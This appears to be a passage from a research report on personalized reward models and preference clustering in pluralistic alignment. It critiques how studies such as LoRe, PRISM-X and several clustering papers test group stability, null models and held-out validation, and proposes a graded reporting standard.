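Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves an ordinary reward model with one direction, Vw̄, for the whole population. Comparing its accuracy with the full model's shows how much the personal terms contribute. The columns of V can be mixed without changing any prediction, so the researchers interpreted only the directions that this mixing leaves unchanged, Vw̄ for the population and V(w̄ + δ_u) for each user.

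The model was applied to two public data sets. The first, Community Alignment, covers five countries, and the sample was 200 of its English-speaking users, with a median of 225 comparisons each. The second, PRISM, contains ratings of chatbot responses by people from 75 countries, and the sample was 1,029 people with a median of 15 held-out comparisons each. A pretrained reward model turned each response into 4,096 numbers, which stayed fixed during training.

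On Community Alignment, the new model predicted about 67% of held-out choices, 3 percentage points more than the pretrained reward model. The shared direction accounted for the whole improvement. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, which is well within the spread between runs. On PRISM, a person's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another randomly chosen user.

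To explain this null result on Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues checked whether the penalty that keeps the personal terms small had suppressed a real signal, but removing it made no difference. They also checked whether some users had too little data, but there was no gain even for the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. In another test, they fitted the shared parts on 140 users and then learned personal terms for 60 new ones. The personal terms lowered accuracy by 1.2 points with five comparisons per new user and by 0.5 points with 50. The shared direction alone beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points on these new users, about as much as on the users it was fitted to.

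### Finding differences that researchers had planted

A null result is informative only if the method can find differences when they exist. Eldagla and colleagues therefore created 60 artificial users who rewarded and penalized different qualities in the same set of 1,200 responses. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users had opposite preferences. On one split of the data, a single direction for everyone predicted 52% of choices, and users' own directions predicted 91%. Averaged over four seeds, a user's own direction was 40 percentage points more accurate at predicting their choices than another user's direction.

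With only one shared reward, LoRe scored 51% on the artificial users, about the same as guessing, while the new model reached 89%. LoRe's weights can't be negative, so with one reward it can't represent a user who dislikes what another likes. With two shared rewards, it caught up. A personalized model can therefore miss real differences between users because of a restriction on its weights.

Good predictions did not guarantee that the model had identified the right user. Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether each user's learned direction was closer to that user's true direction than to anyone else's, and found that this held for only about half of the users. An analyst who grouped people by these directions could therefore put many of them in the wrong group.

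In a second control, the researchers picked a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space, removed any existing preference along it from the PRISM data, and inserted opposite preferences for two groups of users. With 15 comparisons per user, accuracy rose from 54% without the inserted preference to 83% with it, and the model matched 99% of users to the right group. PRISM's few comparisons per person were therefore enough to reveal a strong division.

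However, the planted preference was very strong, at half the typical distance between two responses. If differences between responses were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a random direction would normally capture only about 1/64 of that distance, so the planted preference was roughly 32 times as large as the natural variation along such a direction. Apart from the version with no planted preference, the researchers report only one other strength, which was eight times larger. The experiment therefore doesn't show how weak a real division could be before the method missed it.

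### An accuracy of 98% from brackets and commas

To compare their model with LoRe, Eldagla and colleagues used the code Bose and colleagues released with their 2025 LoRe paper. The code stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected response as a list, so the model's input had extra brackets, quotation marks and commas around every rejected response. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation, without learning anything about preferences.

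With this preprocessing error, LoRe predicted about 98% of held-out choices. After Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses the same way, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the pretrained reward model. They report that Bose and colleagues privately confirmed that the error explained the difference in reported accuracy. Eldagla and colleagues also corrected a second error in the released code, which used the wrong part of the pretrained model as its reference for rewards.

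A held-out test had not caught the error, because the punctuation was the same in the training and test data. Comparing seeds would probably have missed it too. The error made all of LoRe's shared rewards converge on the one direction that detected the punctuation, so different seeds would very likely have produced the same result.

The correction concerns the released preprocessing code, not the idea behind LoRe. Xu and colleagues tested LoRe on survey answers, which have no rejected responses stored as lists, and found that personal information added 5.8 points on the World Values Survey.

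### Same seed, same users or same scores

Eldagla and colleagues also measured how stable the shared direction was when they changed the seed, the split between training and test data, or the users. They used 941 Community Alignment users with at least 100 comparisons each. A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical.

| What changed | Training steps | Average cosine between shared directions | Test accuracy |
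|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (ten runs) | 1,500 | 0.82 | 0.6796 ± 0.0006 |
| Seed (ten runs) | 10,000 | 0.9999 | 0.6814 ± 0.0003 |
| Training and test split (five runs) | 10,000 | 0.865 | 0.6788 ± 0.0019 |
| Users (two separate halves) | – | 0.372 | About 0.67 |

After 1,500 steps, the cosine similarity between pairs of runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.97, and the runs seemed to have found several different solutions. With more training, they all converged on the same one, so the variation came from unfinished training rather than local optima. Accuracy barely showed that training was unfinished, because at 1,500 steps it was already within 0.2 percentage points of its final value.

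The near-perfect agreement between seeds did not extend to different groups of users. When the researchers split the users into two halves and fitted a direction to each, the cosine between the two directions was only 0.372. The two directions still made very similar predictions. Their scores on held-out comparisons had a correlation of 0.92, and the direction from one half predicted the other half's choices with 67.0% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for that half's own direction.

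Two quite different directions can give similar scores because responses vary much more in some respects than in others. Suppose responses differ in only two features, which are unrelated, and the first varies three times as much as the second. One model gives the features weights of 3 and 2, and another gives them 3 and −2. The cosine between the two directions is

(3 × 3 − 2 × 2) / (3² + 2²) = 5/13 ≈ 0.38.

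To find the correlation between the scores, we multiply the first feature's contribution by its larger variance, which is 9 times that of the second:

(9 × 9 − 4) / (9 × 9 + 4) = 77/85 ≈ 0.91.

The models disagree completely about whether the second feature is good or bad, but this rarely affects which response wins. The halves therefore agree well enough for someone who only needs predictions, but not for someone who wants to say what the population values, because that interpretation depends on the direction itself.

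Eldagla and colleagues tried to interpret the shared direction by comparing it with directions for 11 named concepts. The closest was confidence, with a cosine of 0.077, which is small but larger than random directions would normally give. A language model had defined each concept by writing pairs of responses that differed in that quality. When two language models defined the same six concepts, the average cosine between their directions was 0.667, but the cosine for repetition was negative (−0.248). The name an analyst gives to a preference can therefore depend on which language model wrote the examples.

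The shared direction didn't transfer well between data sets either. The directions from PRISM and Community Alignment were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.033, although their scores had a correlation of 0.61. The PRISM direction predicted 59.8% of Community Alignment choices correctly, compared with 63.6% for the pretrained reward model and 70.5% for the direction fitted to Community Alignment.

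### Why personal directions looked stable

Each user's direction was also almost the same in every run, with an average cosine of 0.9998 across seeds. An analyst could easily take this as proof that the model had found a reliable profile for each person. But the complete direction for a user includes the shared direction, which was much larger than the personal part. If the personal part were a hundredth as long as the shared part, at right angles to it, and completely random in each run, two runs would still agree with a cosine of about

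1 / (1 + 0.01²) = 0.9999.

The cosine is therefore high whether the personal part is real, random or absent. When the training and test split changed, the average cosine was 0.8649 for both the users' directions and the shared direction, as we would expect if the personal part had little effect.

Eldagla and colleagues conclude from this similarity that the personal terms carry no reproducible signal. The cosines can't show that either, because a small personal part could be the same in every run. A direct test would remove the shared direction and compare what remains. Even then, agreement between seeds would be weak evidence, since every run fits the same choices. The lack of any gain on held-out choices is much better evidence that the personal terms didn't help.

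### Two very different effects of the starting values

Eldagla and colleagues give two figures for how much the initialization affects accuracy that differ by a factor of about 100. While tuning the model, they found that starting values alone changed validation accuracy by roughly ±0.03. In the ten final runs with 10,000 steps, the spread in test accuracy was ±0.0003.

Longer training can't be the whole explanation, because the spread was already down to ±0.0006 after 1,500 steps. The tuning runs also tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.1 and a wide range of penalties, while the final runs all used the selected settings. Some poor settings may have made training much more sensitive to its starting point. The final runs also kept the same data split and used the larger set of 941 users. Eldagla and colleagues don't explain the difference, so it's unclear which change mattered most.

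The larger figure is as big as the finished model's improvement over the pretrained one, so a lucky start could have looked like a better method during tuning. The penalty settings that the researchers compared differed by only about 0.001, so they gave every configuration the same starting values. This makes the comparison fairer, but doesn't show that the winning settings would have won from another start.

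### Returning to the same people two years later

Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tested personalization on the people whose preferences the models had learned. They invited PRISM participants back two years after the original study, and 530 people from 52 countries took part. Each person talked to four chat models without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters
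- the same model fine-tuned on all PRISM participants' preferences together
- a personalized version, fine-tuned with a separate set of weights for each participant
- a model that received a description of the participant in its instructions

These are complete chat models, not reward models, but the personalized version also represents each participant as a weighted combination of shared components.

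When participants compared the four responses to their opening message, they chose the personalized model 31.8% of the time, the pooled model 28.5%, the ordinary model 22.0% and the model with a written description 17.7%. The personalized model's lead over the pooled one was borderline significant (p = 0.045, or 0.054 after correcting for multiple tests). After a longer conversation, the two did not differ significantly in how often they were ranked first (p = 0.31).

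On a scale from 0 to 100, the personalized model was rated 5.8 points above the ordinary one, and the pooled model 4.3 points above it. The personalized model's advantage over the pooled model, about 1.5 points, was small but statistically significant. Training on everyone's preferences thus produced about three quarters of the personalized model's improvement.

Even the remaining difference may not come from personal information alone. Kirk and colleagues compared one personalized model with one pooled model, and their significance tests account for variation between participants, not between training runs. Two pooled models trained with different seeds might also have received slightly different ratings. None of the four models used another participant's profile, so the study did not test whether it mattered that the profile was the participant's own.

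Some evidence supports the other side. Fine-tuning made responses longer, and people tend to prefer longer responses. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalized model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one on all three main measures, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. They take this as a sign that the individual weights capture preferences beyond length.

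The small benefit was probably not due to people changing their minds about AI. When participants were shown the description of a good AI that they had written in 2023, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Their judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they ranked first in only 68.8% of trials, and this inconsistency limits how well any personalized model can do.

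Gains in tests with simulated users call for particular caution. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each participant, based on their demographic details and stated values. When GPT-4o judged the same four conversations as the participant, it picked the participant's favourite model 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It also ranked the pooled model above the personalized one overall, whereas people had ranked the personalized one slightly higher.

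### How much the null result covers

The results from PRISM-X and Reward Basis Decomposition are compatible, because both suggest that most of what a model can learn from people's choices between chatbot responses is shared by everyone. The survey results in VISTA don't contradict this. Survey questions deal directly with religion, politics and morality, and a person's answer to one often helps predict their answers to others. A choice between two chatbot responses may depend mainly on which is clearer or more helpful, and very little on the person's values.

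Eldagla and colleagues say their result concerns what their method can recover, not whether individual preferences exist. They tested two data sets and one pretrained reward model. That model had learned to score responses for everyone, so its representation of a response may leave out features on which people with different values disagree, or may contain them in a form that a weighted sum of its numbers can't detect.

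The planted controls don't rule this out. In both, the researchers defined the artificial preferences as directions in the pretrained model's representation, so the method was bound to have the information it needed. A stronger control would plant the differences in the text, for instance by having some users prefer responses that defer to tradition, and would assign the labels without using the pretrained model. It would also include users who sometimes contradict themselves.

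An average can also hide a benefit to a small minority, who may be the people who matter most for pluralistic alignment. If personal terms improved predictions by 10 percentage points for four of the 200 Community Alignment users and did nothing for the rest, average accuracy would rise by only 0.002. That is about the same as the spread between runs, so the researchers could easily have missed it.

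The comparison with VISTA also doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the data. LoRe is the only model that both teams tested. Personal information improved its results on surveys, but it did worse than the pretrained reward model on Community Alignment. This suggests that the data are an important part of the explanation, although the two teams prepared and trained LoRe differently. Fitting Reward Basis Decomposition to the World Values Survey, and VISTA to the Community Alignment choices, would help to separate the effects of method and data.

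## What pluralistic alignment papers report about the groups they find

This section covers seven pluralistic alignment papers from 2025 and 2026. They came from searches for recent work that clusters annotators, users or their judgements, so they are not a random sample, and two are short exploratory studies. The papers can show what some researchers leave out, but not how common the omissions are.

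### Discovering groups or improving predictions

Researchers who want to discover groups need to show that a population really contains people with distinct views, so their groups should pass the seed, sample and null-model tests. Other researchers use groups only to improve predictions by pooling data from similar people. They need to show that their groups improve predictions outside the training data more than random groups would. A grouping can pass that test even if it divides a continuum at an arbitrary point.

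Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, mainly want better predictions. In the standard training method that they modify, a language model produces several answers to a prompt and learns from those with above-average rewards. Their version compares each reward R with the past rewards of the user's preference group p:

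A = (R − μ_p) / σ_p,

where μ_p and σ_p are the mean and standard deviation of that group's rewards so far. In one experiment, the model predicts which film a user watched next. The groups come from k-means on age, gender and occupation, so they are demographic segments and not value groups.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, also group users for a practical reason. A company may have to validate every control program for a medical robot, so it can't offer one per user. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, likewise cluster raters to keep one group's preferences from overriding another's.

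Other papers make stronger claims. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2026) sets out to "discover perspectives" among people who label tweets as sexist or not. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) clusters survey participants to identify the distinct viewpoints on a question. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) aims to examine differences between users and better predict their choices.

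The "latent value groups" that Parappan and Henao (2026) identify in *Labels have Human Values* are groups of judgements rather than people. One version of their method runs k-means on the written reasons that accompany each judgement, so the same person can fall into a group about care and solidarity for one judgement and a group about obeying the law for the next. They choose the number of groups by reading summaries of the groups or by checking predictions on validation data. In testing, they assign each judgement to a group using the reason the rater gave for it. Because a reason often reveals the judgement, better predictions with these groups don't show that raters belong to lasting types.

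Some arguments assume that groups exist. The position paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) includes a schematic diagram, with no data, in which users form separate clusters and the average reward falls in the sparse region between them. If preferences instead formed a continuum with a single peak, the average could fall where users are most concentrated.

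### What five papers report

The table compares the five papers that sort people into one lasting set of groups. For Wang, Peters and colleagues, it describes the film experiment.

| | Gopinadh and colleagues | Mohammadi and colleagues | Shashidhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Wang, Peters and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60, simulated | 348 English, 390 Spanish | 21 | 30, simulated | 6,040 |
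| Algorithm | K-means | K-means | Not reported | A form of EM | K-means |
| Number of groups | 3, by silhouette | 3 in English, by silhouette; 3 in Spanish, for other reasons | 2, reason not reported | 2, 3 and 5, set by hand | 10; also tried 1 to 50 |
| Restarts | 20 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Seed for the grouping | 42 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
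| Agreement between runs | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Null model | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Populations without planted groups, in figures only | Random group labels |
| Test on new people | Yes, a quarter of the raters | Partly: test annotators helped define the groups | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

None of the five papers reports how closely the groups from two runs match, although rerunning k-means on data from a few hundred people takes seconds. Mohammadi and colleagues have published their code, which may contain the missing settings.

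Only Gopinadh and colleagues state both the number of restarts and the seed, but they give a single seed. They report an ARI of 0.443, but it compares their clusters with the three groups they planted, who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers. With three equal groups, this score corresponds to about one rater in five being in the wrong group. Even so, accuracy on held-out raters rose from 46.9% with one reward model to 67.9% with three.

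The paper attributes the single model's poor result to a majority dominating two minorities. But each planted group had 20 raters, so any majority must have come from the clustering or the data split.

### Two or three groups of Spanish annotators

In the data that Mohammadi and colleagues used, six annotators labelled each tweet. Each set of six labelled the same 57 or so tweets, and no two sets shared any. The researchers described every annotator by three numbers: the share of tweets they called sexist, how often they agreed with the majority of their set, and the entropy of their labels. If p is the share of tweets called sexist, the entropy is

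H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It depends only on p, and is the same for someone who calls 20% of tweets sexist as for someone who calls 80% sexist.

For the English annotators, the silhouette score was highest with three groups, at 0.43. On average, their members called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist. For the Spanish annotators, the score was higher with two groups (0.465) than with three (0.349), but the researchers chose three. They explain that the two-group solution put annotators who called 7% of tweets sexist together with others who called 89% sexist. With three groups, the average distance between an annotator's share and the group's mean fell from 9.9 to 5.9 percentage points. Each group had at least 17% of annotators, and neighbouring means were about 20 points apart. With four groups, two of the means were almost the same. Choosing three also matched the number of groups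 used for English.

These are good reasons if the aim is to train three models that label tweets at different rates, but they don't show that Spanish annotators come in three kinds. The published means and spreads of the three groups imply that the annotators' shares have an overall standard deviation of about 14.8 points. If the shares followed a single bell curve with this spread, cutting it into groups the size of the Spanish ones (the bottom 17%, middle 60% and top 23%) would give means about 20.7 points apart. The actual means are 20.4 points apart, so dividing a continuum would explain the gaps just as well.

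The groups also depend on how the researchers described the annotators. When they left out the share of tweets each annotator called sexist and again formed three groups, the ARI with the original groups was 0.711 in English but only 0.142 in Spanish.

Another difficulty is that an annotator's share depends on which tweets they received. If half of all tweets were sexist and each set of annotators received 57 at random, the proportion of sexist tweets in a set would have a standard deviation of

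√(0.5 × 0.5 / 57) ≈ 6.6 percentage points.

That is a third of the distance between neighbouring groups, so some annotators may have ended up in a group because of the tweets they were given to label rather than their views. Mohammadi and colleagues left out features derived from the tweets' content partly for this reason, but the share of tweets an annotator called sexist can also depend on which tweets they were given.

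They then trained one language model per group. In English, the best version's combined vote matched the majority label for 90.3% of test tweets, but this measures the three models' combined performance. The test of a single group uses much less data. Only three of the English test annotators belong to the group that called the most tweets sexist, so the test for that group shows whether a model can imitate those three people.

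### Twenty-one workers and a gain of about one point

Shashidhar and colleagues trained a reward model on records of people choosing the better of two summaries of a Reddit post. The model also learned a list of 16 numbers for each of 21 workers, which the researchers used to divide the workers into two groups. A single model for everyone identified the preferred summary in 52.1% of test pairs, while the models for the two groups scored 53.2% and 52.7%.

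The paper doesn't give the number of test pairs for these workers, so we can calculate only a lower limit for the sampling error. The filtered data for a larger set of 40 workers contain about 150,000 pairs, and the researchers kept 30% for testing, so there were at most 45,000 test pairs. If each group had half of them, the standard error of a group's score would be

√(0.53 × 0.47 / 22,500) ≈ 0.33 percentage points.

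The second group's gain of 0.6 points would then be less than two standard errors. With 5,000 test pairs in total, the standard error would be about 1 point, and neither gain would be clearly distinguishable from sampling noise.

The comparison is also weak because the single model's score covers all the workers, while each group model's score appears to cover only its own group. One group may contain workers whose choices are easier to predict. To rule this out, the researchers would have to score the single model on each group separately.

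The learned lists look much like random numbers. The researchers measured how similar the workers' lists were, using lists of 8 numbers as well as 16. The highest similarity they mention is 0.80 with 8 numbers and 0.45 with 16. If the lists pointed in random directions, we would expect about one of the 210 pairs among the 21 workers to exceed 0.80 with 8 numbers, and about seven to exceed 0.45 with 16. None of the pairs the researchers single out as similar with 8 numbers are among those they single out with 16.

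This pattern could arise if training barely changed the lists from their random starting values. The two groups would then depend mainly on the seed. Training again from another seed would test this, but the paper reports no such run.

### Fitting groups and rewards together

PREC, a method from Kim and colleagues, groups users while it learns a reward model for each group. The 30 simulated users care to different degrees about three qualities of a robot's movement, including stable posture and steady direction, and label short clips of movement as good or bad. PREC assigns each user to the group whose reward model best explains their labels. It then retrains each group's model, giving members' labels a weight of 1 and everyone else's a weight of 0.05, and repeats both steps. The small weight for outsiders' labels keeps a small group's model from overfitting to its few members.

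Kim and colleagues prove that these steps, like those of ordinary EM, never lower the quantity PREC maximizes, but the groups can still depend on the starting values. They report results for three seeds, but each seed draws a new population of users, so the error bands can't show whether the same users would be grouped together again from different starting values.

Because the users are simulated, the researchers could check whether PREC grouped people with similar true preferences. They calculated the silhouette from the true preferences, with 50 labels per user:

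| Method | Two groups | Three groups | Five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| PREC | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Best alternative | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.27 |
| Random groups | 0.03 | −0.08 | −0.22 |

PREC's advantage grew with the number of groups, but that number is a setting. The figures include populations with no planted groups, which PREC also divided into two, three and five groups.

A further experiment suggests that the groups are mainly a way to cope with scarce data. On one simulated robot, group models did much better than individual models when each user had labelled between 10 and 50 clips. With 500 labels per user, individual models gave users higher average satisfaction. This suggests that members of the same group wanted different things, because otherwise individual models could have matched the group models but should not have outperformed them.

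### When a score depends on the number of groups

Poole-Dayan and colleagues use groups to measure whether a chatbot's answer represents the range of reasonable views on a question. They recruited 1,208 Americans, each of whom answered three of 60 questions, or about 60 people per question. Participants wrote their own view, voted on at least ten statements by others, and rated how well eight language models represented their perspective. The researchers clustered participants by their votes, using a version of the method used by Polis. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group gives the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5, and a model's score is the average share of viewpoints covered. The eight models scored between 0.35 and 0.41.

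For each question, the researchers tried various settings and seeds and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette score. This helps avoid poor local optima, but it also selects the run in which the groups look most distinct. In a separate analysis, the researchers report that the groups reflect genuine differences in perspective.

If another run found a different number of groups, the score could change even though the answer and its ratings stayed the same. The researchers found six viewpoints on gun control, so an answer that covered two of them would score 2/6, or 0.33. If another seed merged the four uncovered viewpoints into two, the same answer would score 2/4, or 0.5. The researchers also report a version that weights each viewpoint by its number of supporters, which this merger would not change. One of the six viewpoints had the support of only about 5% of participants, or roughly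 three people.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining coverage with validity, which is the share of an answer's viewpoints that people support. Validity would also depend on the clustering if the list of supported viewpoints came from the clustering.

An earlier version of the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, with 100 participants and 30 questions, ranked OpenAI's o4-mini first, while the full study ranked DeepSeek V3 first. The choice of questions may explain the change in ranking better than the clustering does, because in the full study o4-mini came first on one set of questions and last on another by the weighted score.

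### Equal accuracy with different groups

Researchers often repeat training with several seeds and report the average accuracy with an error bar. A small error bar shows that accuracy varies little between runs, but which people are grouped together may still change from run to run.

Suppose half of 400 users prefer long answers and half prefer short ones, and each half is split evenly between people who prefer a formal tone and people who prefer a casual one. Half of the test questions are about length and half are about tone. One run groups the users by length. It correctly predicts every choice about length and half of the choices about tone, for an accuracy of 75%. Another run groups them by tone and also scores 75%. The error bar on accuracy is zero, but the ARI between the two groupings is about 0, as low as for random groups.

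The film experiment by Wang, Peters and colleagues shows that accuracy can depend very little on who is in which group. They replaced some of the group labels on their training examples with random ones. The ARI values in the table are calculated assuming that the ten groups were equally large.

| Labels replaced at random | ARI with the original labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 75.7% |
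| 25% | 0.56 | 75.2% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 74.3% |
| 75% | 0.06 | 73.9% |
| All | 0 | 72.0% |

Replacing half the labels changed the grouping drastically but lowered accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points. With entirely random labels, the method did about as well as the standard one, which scored 71.9%. This is good evidence that the original groups carried information useful for prediction, but it doesn't show that these ten groups are the right ones. A separate silhouette analysis favoured 20 groups, and the most accurate version used 25.

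Researchers who only want AI systems to reflect disagreement may not need to assign people to groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a small set of reward functions that together match how people's preferences divide between responses. Group membership matters more when a system shows it to users. Wang, Peters and colleagues recommend letting users see and change their preference group. Users who looked would see what kind of person the system classifies them as, and a new seed might put them in a different group without any visible change in accuracy.

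## What studies of value groups should report

Psychologists began writing reporting rules for inferred groups well before alignment researchers started clustering annotators. These rules mainly cover random starts and model fit. They barely cover whether two runs group the same people together, which matters most when someone acts on the groups.

### What existing checklists ask

*The GRoLTS-Checklist* (van de Schoot, Sijbrandij and colleagues, 2017) lists 16 items, drawn up with a panel of experts, for latent trajectory studies to report. These studies group people by how they change over time, for example by whether stress symptoms fade or persist after a trauma. Item 9 is the number of random starts and final iterations, and the accompanying advice is to use at least 50 to 100 sets of starting values. Other items include the software, the size of every class in every model, the fit of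 a one-class model, and the command files. Each item is scored yes or no according to whether the study reports it, so a study that reports using a single start satisfies item 9 as fully as one that reports using a thousand.

Guides to latent class analysis give similar advice, but only two include numbers, according to *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology* (Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues, 2025). One recommends 50 to 100 starts or more. The other recommends up to 2,000 for complex models, with the program continuing the best 500. Mplus, the most popular program, runs 20 starts by default and continues four of them.

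The guides treat validation on other data as optional and describe two ways to do it. An analyst can repeat the whole analysis on a second data set and check whether it produces the same number and kind of classes, or fix every parameter at its original value and test how well that model fits the new answers. Sorgente and colleagues prefer the second method, which is stricter because the classes can't adapt to the new data.

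*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a 32-item checklist for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim. Authors who follow it name the population that the claim is about, identify the exact version of the data and code, and supply a script that reproduces every result. The checklist doesn't cover research that mainly develops new methods, such as a typical paper at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. Many pluralistic alignment papers are of that type, but any that report discovering perspectives in a population are making a scientific claim.

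NeurIPS has its own checklist, which includes a question on whether authors report error bars, for instance across random seeds. Kapoor and colleagues point out that the version used in 2020 had no question about the population behind a claim. Omitting that question is reasonable for a benchmark score but leaves a large gap when the claim is about what people value.

Reviews of published work show that authors rarely follow even the modest rules. The trajectory studies in the table are about post-traumatic stress, and the latent class analyses come from a random tenth of the psychology articles that Sorgente and colleagues found.

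| Reported in the study | 38 trajectory studies (van de Schoot and colleagues) | 313 latent class analyses (Sorgente and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts | 1 (3%) | 16% |
| A model with one class | 63% | 60% of the 279 that listed their models |
| Analysis code | 2 (5%) | 5 (1.6%) |
| Validation on a second data set | Not counted | 4 (1.3%) |
| Validation on another part of the sample | Not counted | 12 (3.8%) |

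Only two of the four second data sets contained the same kind of people as the original. Smaller reviews found similar gaps in reporting. None of the eight studies of physical activity in *A systematic scoping review of latent class analysis* reported the number of random starts, and none of the studies in *The Application of Latent Class Analysis for Investigating Population Child Mental Health* shared its command files. Many of these researchers probably used several starts, since common programs do so by default, but readers can't tell whether they used enough.

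### What the checklists leave out

A study could satisfy every item described above and still produce different groups with each new seed, because neither a recurring best likelihood nor a small error bar on accuracy guarantees stable groups. REFORMS has items on the outcome variable and the train-test split, which suit a predictive model. A clustering of survey answers has no outcome variable, so researchers must work out for themselves how to evaluate it fairly.

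The one-class model is the closest thing to a null model in the psychology checklists. Van de Schoot and colleagues illustrate its use with invented results in which three classes look best until the analyst includes a one-class model. In latent class analysis, however, a single class means that the answers to different questions are unrelated. Almost any value questionnaire contains related questions, so the one-class model will fit worse than models with more classes even if people differ only by degree.

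Some latent class guides warn about this as the "salsa effect", where the classes are mild, medium and hot versions of the same profile. None of the 313 analyses that Sorgente and colleagues reviewed mentioned it. A plot of the classes will show the pattern, but not how often the method would produce such classes from data without groups.

### A graded standard

The standard in the table is this report's proposal, and no journal or conference has adopted it as a rule. The steps run roughly from least to most demanding. A prediction paper uses groups only to pool data from similar people, whereas a discovery claim is a claim that the groups exist in the population.

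| Step | Failure it catches | Prediction paper | Discovery claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the code, seeds and each person's group | Nobody can repeat the grouping or compare it with another | Needed | Needed |
| Run many starts; report the spread of fit and of ARI | The published run was unusual | Spread of accuracy is enough | Needed |
| Report stability group by group | A small group vanishes while the overall ARI stays high | Can skip | Needed |
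| Check convergence | Unfinished fitting looks like several solutions | Needed | Needed |
| Compare with a null model | The method has sliced a continuum | Compare with random groups instead | Needed |
| Run a planted control | The method would have missed real groups | Needed if it finds no benefit | Needed |
| Test on held-out people | The groups work only for those who defined them | Needed | Needed |
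| Replicate on a new sample | The groups reflect one sample | Can skip | Needed |

These exemptions don't apply to prediction papers whose systems show people their group or give each group separate weight in training. The developers of these systems need to know who changes groups when the seed changes, so they should report the ARI and the stability of each group.

If a study publishes each person's group under an anonymous number, other researchers can calculate an ARI against their own results even if they can't rerun the original program. Gelauff found that the votes exported from Polis conversations don't reproduce the exported groups, so the intermediate states would have to be public too. Studies should also report the software version with the seed, because an update can change the algorithm or its defaults.

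A small group can disappear without much effect on the overall ARI. For example, a published grouping might divide 2,000 people into groups of 1,000, 900 and 100. If a rerun keeps each of the two large groups together but splits the group of 100 evenly between them, the ARI between the two runs is still 0.90, which most readers would call excellent, even though a group containing 5% of the people has disappeared. The analyst can detect this by matching each published group to the most similar group in the rerun and calculating their overlap, the number of people in both divided by the number in either. The overlap is about 0.95 for each of the large groups but only 0.05 for the small one.

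Researchers should report how many runs converged, as Wang and colleagues did for their physics survey, because dropping failed runs can make a method look more stable than it is. They should also report how much the fit varied across runs. For neural networks, they should show that longer training doesn't change the groups, since accuracy can level off long before the parameters do.

Null data should closely resemble the real answers, including their skew and the correlations between questions, because skewed and correlated scores can produce false types by themselves. The analyst then runs the complete procedure on each null data set, including the step that chooses the number of groups. If the silhouette is higher in the real data than in all of 99 null data sets, the p-value is 1/100. This result rules out only the continuum that the analyst simulated.

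A planted control should match the claimed group, so if a paper reports a 5% minority with moderately different values, the planted group should be about that size and differ about that much. Eldagla and colleagues varied how far apart their artificial users were and compared two methods on the same seeds, so neither method benefited from a luckier start. Plotting recovery against the strength of the difference shows readers which differences the method would have missed.

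Analysts who test groups on held-out survey respondents can easily make the test circular by using the same answers to place a person in a group and to judge the group. They can instead assign each new person using half of the questions, predict that person's answers to the other half, and compare these predictions with those from random groups of the same sizes.

For the last step, half of the original sample is a weak substitute for new data, because both halves answered the same questions at the same time. Checking against that half will expose a group that depends on a few unusual respondents, but not one that comes from the wording of the questionnaire. A discovery claim is therefore much stronger if the new survey also uses differently worded questions about the same values.

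### Choosing the number of runs

The number of runs should depend on how rare a rival solution the researcher wants to catch. If a rival appears in a share p of runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of runs | Chance of missing a rival found in 10% of runs | Chance of missing a rival found in 5% of runs | Most common rival still plausible if all runs agree |
|---|---|---|---|
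| 10 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 26% |
| 30 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.08 | 6% |
| 100 | Below 0.0001 | 0.006 | 3% |

The last column gives how often a rival answer must occur across runs for the chance of missing it to fall to 5%, which is roughly 3/n for n runs. Ten identical results could therefore still miss a different answer that occurs in a quarter of all runs. Thirty runs is a sensible minimum for a discovery claim, and there is seldom a reason to stop at thirty with k-means or a small latent class model.

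Thirty runs are usually enough to find the rival grouping but too few to estimate precisely how common it is. If it appears in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true share is about 2% to 27%.

A "run" here means the whole procedure behind the published result. If the authors kept the best of 100 starts, each run consists of 100 starts, and 30 runs require 3,000. If they store the result of every start, they can see which other solutions exist and how well they fit. They can also compare the best solution from each run to see whether another analyst following the same procedure would publish the same groups.

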